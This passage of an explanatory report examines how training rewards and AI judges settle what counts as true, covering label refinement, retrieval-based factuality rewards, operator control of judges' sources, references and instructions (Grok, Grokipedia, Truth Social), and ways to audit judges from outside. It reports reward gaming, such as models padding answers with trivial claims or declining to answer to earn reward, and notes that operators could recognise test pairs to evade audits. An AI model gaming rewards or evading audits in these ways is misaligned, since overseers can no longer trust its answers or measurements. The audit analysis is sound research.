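Correct answers often become more common early in training, even on questions with wrong labels, because the model learns from the correctly labelled ones. Online Label Refinement, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses this to correct labels. After a few passes, it replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer has been growing more common and was usually the majority answer in earlier passes. Otherwise it keeps the original label.

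With half the labels wrong, the method raised average accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong labels were active and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were inactive. Fewer than 5% of the replacements were wrong. When 90% of the labels were wrong and active, the method brought accuracy back only to 25.1%, about the model's starting accuracy.

The method cannot identify which labels were wrong, so it can also replace a correct one. Suppose the key correctly lists "India", but five of the model's eight answers are "China". If "China" passes both tests, it becomes the label, and each "India" then gets −1.29. The requirement for a growing majority offers some protection, because training on a correct key penalises "China" and should make it less common. But this fails if the model never answers "India". No answer then earns a reward, so training on this question doesn't make "China"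 less common, and training on other questions may make the model more confident in it. Yang and colleagues exclude questions whose correct answer the model cannot produce, and they assume in their theory that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. Neither condition is sure to hold for a recent fact that contradicts most of a model's training data.

Dropping the answer key and rewarding the majority answer on every question removes even that protection. Rahman and colleagues found that this helped only models specialised in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved for a while in science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output that maximised agreement. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose paying for true labels on a small set of carefully chosen questions and using the model's own labels for the rest.

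Developers can also make corrections easier to inspect. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies accepted changes between rounds of training and saves a list of them. A person can then check the replaced labels before the next round, starting with those whose originals came from a reliable source.

### Rewards from retrieved documents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a question usually has a short answer or a set of tests. For longer factual answers, some developers use retrieved documents as the reference. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual method of checking, which is to split each answer into separate claims and compare every claim with the evidence. The paper also notes that this is slow, a serious drawback when every answer must be checked during training.

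*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A judge reads the whole answer with the retrieved passages and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. An answer of "I don't know" therefore earns a full reward. In Qwen3-8B, this training cut the share of wrong answers to short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model declined to answer more often. On PopQA, it declined to answer 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

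For comparison, the same experiments used a reward based on support, which gives more credit when the documents confirm more of an answer's claims. This reward also reduced errors, but the model learned to add true statements that were irrelevant or trivial. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the same idea to reasoning by rewarding each sentence that follows from the supplied evidence.

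The choice between the two rewards determines what a model would learn from a faulty document. The table follows from the rewards' definitions and assumes that the judge compares every answer correctly.

| Retrieved documents | Reward for avoiding contradiction | Reward for supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| State the true answer | Favours the true answer and "I don't know" | Favours the true answer |
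| Do not mention the subject | Treats all answers alike, so gives no signal | Gives no credit for the true answer |
| State a false answer | Favours the false answer and "I don't know" | Favours the false answer |
| Contradict each other | Favours "I don't know" | Can give credit to both answers |

Avoiding contradiction is therefore the safer standard when the search finds nothing useful. It does not protect against a false document, although the damage may differ from that in mathematics. A model that had given the true answer could learn to repeat the document's false one or to stop answering. If the model already declines often, declining is the easier change to learn, and a developer might mistake this change for better judgement about uncertainty.

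Chen and colleagues' main experiments used web search results without planting false pages, so they show that the method works despite ordinary search errors but don't test how it responds to deliberate falsehoods. They saved up to ten pages for each question before training began, so an outdated or planted page would be reused on every pass. They also measured errors in long answers by comparing claims with retrieved text. If the same false statement appeared in both the training pages and the evaluation text, the measured error rate would fall as the model learned to repeat it. The results on PopQA, which has its own answer key, are less exposed to this problem.

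*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts in advance and using a second model to estimate whether the remaining claims are true. A page planted after the checklist is complete can't affect the reward, but an error already on the list would affect it throughout training, and the second model can also judge claims incorrectly.

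## How an operator can set what a judge counts as true

An outsider who wants to change a verdict has to get a false text into the checker's search results. An operator has no such difficulty, because the operator already decides what the judge reads, how much weight the text gets and what happens after the verdict. Let S be the collection of sources that a search step may use, i the operator's instructions, and A the rule that turns a verdict into an action. Then

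r = search(q, S)

v = J(q, r, c, i)

action = A(v)

The operator can narrow S, write r directly, use i to make r final, and choose A so that a rejected answer never reaches anyone. The operator doesn't need access to the model's weights to do any of this. Most of the documented cases involve models that answer questions, but two involve software that grades text.

### Choosing the sources

Truth Social, the social network run by Donald Trump's media company, launched an AI search tool in August 2025. The search company Perplexity supplies the technology and lets its customers choose which sites the tool draws on. For Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), reporters put seven questions to the tool and to the public version of Perplexity at about the same time, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election and whether the new *Naked Gun* film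 was any good.

On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, and the two versions had no sources in common. Most of the answers were still broadly similar, so the test is evidence of narrow sourcing but not of false answers.

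The evidence that Truth Social set the limit is indirect. A Perplexity spokesperson told Axios that any such restriction would come from Truth Social's side. Trump's company did not reply, and its announcement had not mentioned a restriction. In a later check by the Columbia Journalism Review, all ten sources the tool cited for the latest news on the Iran war were from Fox News.

This tool answers questions and does not grade anything, but if a judge used the same sources, the effect would be greatest on subjects those outlets don't cover. A judge told to reject unsupported claims would reject a true claim that only other outlets had reported, even if every article it read was accurate. Retrieving more articles from the same few outlets would not help much.

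### Writing the reference

The operator can also skip the search and write the reference. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) gave an early description of this control in *JudgeLM*. They trained models with 7 to 33 billion parameters to score pairs of answers by imitating GPT-4's scores. They noted that once a judge had learned to use reference answers, an operator could change its preferences by changing those answers, without further training. They presented this as an advantage because a single judge could then serve operators with different needs.

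One example uses a riddle that asks how many birds are left on a tree after a person shoots one of the five there. One candidate answers four and the other answers none. With a reference that gives four, the judge scored the candidates 10 and 1. With a reference in which the startled birds all fly away, it scored them 3 and 10. In explaining the second pair of scores, the judge still wrote that four birds would be left, but it marked that answer down for contradicting the reference.

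Both answers to the riddle are defensible, so an operator can reasonably pick either. The same procedure also works on questions with only one true answer. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often changing the reference reverses the scores, but Lee and colleagues later found that GPT-5 almost always followed a plausible false reference. Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 changed its scores for most pairs of answers when it received a reference. Some of those scores might have changed anyway, since judges often give different marks when grading the same answer twice.

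A company can also write a reference that other companies' systems use. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) finds that much of Grokipedia's text derives from Wikipedia, but that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many pairs matched closely, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

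In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, against 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia. The figures come from Ahrefs, the search marketing company where Law works. They may overstate Grokipedia's current influence, because Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a sharp fall in its visibility in the same services by April. In all of these cases, a model was answering a question, and xAI only wrote the text, while the chatbot's own developer let Grokipedia into the search results.

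Grokipedia also has an AI judge, because Grok decides whether to accept changes to the articles. People can suggest corrections, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by February most suggestions came from Grok too. If Grok has a fact wrong, it can propose the error and then approve it.

xAI's Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. According to the summary of their figures in The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*, none of the six million articles had changed since 24 April, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review. A checker that retrieved one of these articles in August would have received a text at least three months old, with no notice from xAI that updates had ended.

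### Telling the model what to trust

A judge may not follow a reference that contradicts what it learned in training, so an operator can instruct it to treat the reference as final. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, this instruction made GPT-4o follow false references more often, though not every time.

Training can also teach a judge to use a reference. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge without references, and its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1% when they gave it references. A judge trained with references reached 80.2%. GPT-4 had also seen the references, so part of this gain came from the judge learning to change its scores as GPT-4 did.

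Instructions can also tell a model to ignore certain sources. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a line in Grok's published instructions that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without approval, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

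Grok was answering questions, but the same instruction would have been especially powerful in a judge's prompt. It excluded sources by their conclusion, whereas blocking a website leaves other sites that can report the same thing. A judge that obeyed the instruction could never find support for the claim that Musk spreads misinformation, however many independent sources made the case. It could still find sources that disputed the claim, so it would probably reject any candidate answer that made the claim.

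Five months later xAI changed the instructions again and told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This control is weaker, since the model can still use a news report. It also applied to an answering model, but in a judge it would lower the weight of press reports relative to whatever else the search returned, such as posts on social media or a company's own statements.

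### Acting on the verdict

A verdict affects people only when somebody acts on it. An operator can block rejected answers, rank approved answers higher in a list, or use verdicts as rewards in training. A model trained this way learns the reference's errors as well as its correct claims. Governments can also attach consequences to test results, and China and the United States have done so in very different ways.

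The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the official registration and testing of public AI services. Under this national standard, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. These include gender discrimination and copyright infringement, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and software checks the answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks.

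The software can use keywords or a classification model, which sorts text into categories. A classification model that checks answers acts as a judge. It need not be a language model, and it may have learned the rules from labelled examples instead of reading a reference. The state sets the list of risks, while the provider writes the questions and the criteria for recognising each risk.

A provider also may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means material in 29 of the list's 31 categories. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. One set of rules can therefore determine what a model learns, how the provider grades it and what the provider corrects. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation,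 says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

The standard is looser about accuracy, requiring providers to take steps to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These usually agree, but when a new scientific result contradicts what most people believe, the provider has to choose which one the model should follow.

The US government has used its purchasing to set requirements for language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy. New contracts for language models must require "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking",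 which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance for its own contracts.

Agencies must ask each vendor for basic documents, such as the model's usage policy, and for a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of tests for political bias. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Vought exempts national security systems, though he encourages agencies to apply the principles there where feasible.

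Vought's guidance contains no answer key and does not require a judge. It exerts control through decisions to buy or cancel, and it applies mostly to answering models. But somebody still has to decide whether a disputed answer is truthful. Evidence can settle the matter if the facts are well documented. Otherwise, an official's opinion could become the standard in practice, and a vendor that wants to keep the contract would have a reason to train its model to match. The guidance makes this possible but is not evidence that it has happened.

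### What an operator has authority over

When a shop shortens its return window from thirty days to fourteen, the new window is a fact because the shop sets the policy. But if a medicine makes some patients drowsy, a pharmacy can't change that by stating in its reference text that the medicine never causes drowsiness.

An operator can make some statements true by deciding them, such as those about its prices, opening hours, house style or competition rules. On matters it can't decide, such as election results, side effects and the causes of a fire, its documents are only evidence. They may be the best evidence available, but other evidence can outweigh them.

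A shop can set its refund policy, but consumer law may still give a customer the right to return a faulty kettle after the policy's window has closed. A judge given only the policy can correctly approve "our policy allows returns for fourteen days", but it should not approve "you have no right to a refund". The shop also can't change the terms for people who bought under the old ones, so the judge needs the policy that applied on the date of purchase.

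An electoral commission certifies results, so its record is the right reference for who officially won. A company that operates a search tool can quote that record but has no authority to change it. The commission's own authority covers only the official result. Whether officials counted the votes correctly is a factual question that courts and auditors can examine.

A single answer often mixes claims the operator can decide with claims that depend on outside evidence. Suppose a hospital's assistant writes, "We prescribe this drug first, and it is safe in pregnancy." The hospital decides which drug its doctors try first, so its prescribing list settles that claim. Whether the drug is safe in pregnancy depends on medical evidence. If the judge treats the list as final for the whole sentence, it also lets the hospital decide what counts as true about the drug's safety.

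A government can ban a true statement, but the ban doesn't make it false. Under the Chinese standard, an answer could be accurate and still harm the national image. A checker that labels this answer "false" instead of "prohibited" misstates the rule. A model trained on the "false" label may learn to deny the fact, while one trained on "prohibited" may learn only to avoid mentioning it.

### When the judge disagrees

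A judge that obeys the operator can use recent or private information it did not learn in training, and staff can correct a mistake in the reference within minutes.

But a judge that follows the reference also approves the pharmacy's false statement about drowsiness. The patient, who did not choose the reference and may not know it exists, is the most likely to be harmed. A judge that overrode the pharmacy's text would protect the patient if the judge was right.

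To be accurate, the judge should override references only on questions where its own answers are wrong less often than they are. For a shop's return window, perhaps 1% of references contain a typing error, while the judge could be wrong more than half the time because it can only infer the answer from other shops. For a famous election, the judge might be wrong 1% of the time, while an operator with a political motive might supply references that are wrong far more often. However, nobody can look up the error rate of an operator who is trying to deceive.

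This comparison covers accuracy but not power. A judge that overrides references enforces beliefs that its developer shaped by choosing the training data and methods. Thousands of operators may use the same model, so one false belief could produce the same wrong verdict in all their systems, even where an operator had supplied an accurate reference. Developers also have their own interests. Grok's February instruction protected the owner of the company that built the model, whatever the employee intended. A developer could train the same preference into a judge's weights, leaving no written instruction for users to find.

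As a compromise, the judge can grade against the reference and report separately whether the reference seems correct. The pharmacy's false statement would then produce the result "matches the reference; reference may be wrong". A person could review such results when they concern a drug and ignore them when they concern the shop's opening hours. This works only if the judge detects that the reference may be wrong and reports it. When Shah and colleagues gave four judges a similar option for documents that might have been replaced, only Gemini used it often. For an automatic filter, the operator also has to write a rule for handling each case until someone reviews it.

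### Publishing and limiting the reference

Because xAI publishes Grok's instructions, users in the February case could read the line, object to it and quickly get it removed. Nolan quotes Babuschkin as saying that the system was working as it should. xAI had announced nothing about the halt at Grokipedia, but people could also detect it from public records, which showed the queue of waiting suggestions.

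Readers of a published reference can check its claims, its date and its omissions. They can't tell from the text alone whether the deployed judge receives the same version, or whether a hidden instruction changes how the judge uses it. Some references have to stay private. A hospital can't publish patients' records, and a benchmark's answer key loses its value if developers train on it. In those cases, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of the reference and let an auditor check the judge's text against it. A match would show that the operator had not swapped the reference, but not whether the reference was true.

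Vought treats disclosure as a partial excuse. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A user can therefore ask for a partisan speech, and a developer may be able to keep a slanted instruction if users can easily see it. Disclosure helps users recognise the slant, but it helps them much less when a filter blocks an answer without telling them.

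An operator can also limit the subjects on which a reference is final. A shop might list returns, delivery and prices, and have the judge answer "outside the reference" for everything else. An auditor can test this by submitting questions just beyond the list, such as one about product safety. The limit doesn't protect against a false statement on a listed subject. The operator could also abuse it by listing "product safety" as a matter of company policy, so the list should be public.

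The Chinese standard includes a check on filters that block too much. Besides the questions that a model must refuse, providers need at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of at least 300 of these. This test would expose a service that avoids whole subjects, but because it counts refusals, a model could still pass by giving evasive or one-sided answers.

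### Labelling the verdict

Operators could replace the verdict "true" with "agrees with the supplied text", which is accurate even when the text is false. If the label also gives the source's name and date, as in "agrees with the returns policy of 3 May", readers know which document to check. The label does not show what the operator left out of the document, and some readers will probably still take it as a guarantee of truth.

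Labeling a verdict "agrees with the text" instead of "true" matters only if somebody reads the label. In training, the verdict becomes a number, and a reward of 1 has the same effect under either label. If a filter silently removes a rejected answer, the user never sees the label. To inform the user, the operator would have to say that it had withheld an answer and name the document that the answer contradicted.

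Citations are similarly limited because they show which sources a system used but not which ones the operator excluded. The links under the Truth Social answers were accurate, but a user who saw only that tool could not have known that the public version of Perplexity cited entirely different sources for the same questions.

### Testing a judge from outside

A tester who can't see the reference can still learn something about it from a judge's verdicts. The tester writes two answers to the same question that differ only in one contested claim, such as whether a medicine causes drowsiness. The length, tone and degree of confidence stay the same. The judge then grades each answer separately.

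If only one answer passes, something in the system favours that answer's claim. If both pass, the reference may not mention the claim, or the judge may have overlooked it. If both fail, it is probably because of something the answers share, such as a subject the operator blocks.

A single pair is weak evidence because judges are inconsistent. Suppose that a judge has no preference and accepts any answer with a probability of 0.9. The chance that exactly one answer in a pair passes is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The tester therefore needs many pairs, with the claims A and B expressed in different ways, and can calculate

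preference = share of pairs where only A passes − share of pairs where only B passes

Suppose the judge passes only A in 12 of 20 pairs, only B in two, and both or neither in the other six. Its preference for A is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the judge favored neither answer, the 14 split pairs would divide at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 1% of the time. Submitting one pair 20 times would be less informative, because it would show only whether the judge responds consistently to that wording.

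A strong preference can be correct. A judge should accept the true winner of an election and reject the loser every time, which gives a preference of 1. The test shows what the system treats as true, but the tester needs independent evidence to decide whether the system is right. Equal treatment is a better standard for matters of opinion, such as whether a tax is fair.

Vought mentions a related method, in which vendors test pairs of prompts on political subjects. For example, a tester might ask a model to summarise the strongest criticisms of each of two parties, then compare the answers. This can reveal whether the answering model treats the parties differently, but not how a judge grades answers about them.

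It is also hard to tell from outside tests whether a judge's preference comes from the reference, the operator's instructions or the judge's training. An auditor with the operator's cooperation can separate these causes by changing the reference. The table assumes that the deployed reference supports claim A. In the middle column the judge has no belief about the claim, and in the last column it believes A and ignores the reference.

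| Reference given to the judge | Result if the reference decides | Result if the judge's own belief decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed reference, which supports A | Prefers A | Prefers A |
| None | No preference | Prefers A |
| Edited copy, which supports B | Prefers B | Prefers A |

An outsider has access only to the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The bird riddle test compared the first and third rows, and the scores changed with the reference. An order in the prompt to favour A would produce the same pattern as a belief in A, so the auditor should repeat the test without the operator's instructions.

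Tests can also miss a rule that applies to only one subject. A test about drowsiness doesn't show how the judge treats an election, and an average over many subjects can hide a rule about one of them. In the Chinese test, if a provider's bank of 2,000 questions included 50 on one risk, a model could fail all 50 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. It would still be well above the 90% pass mark if it did well on the rest. An operator could also recognise a well-known set of test pairs and treat them differently from ordinary traffic, so testers need to write new pairs and submit them through ordinary accounts.

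Finally, a result may not stay valid for long. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's average share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% in late July and early August to 0.52% in mid-August. The monitoring company Promptwatch, which supplied the figures, suspected ChatGPT had changed how it selects sources but could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Repeated tests can show roughly when a system changed, but an auditor would need the operator's records of its source lists, references and instructions to find out who changed it and why.
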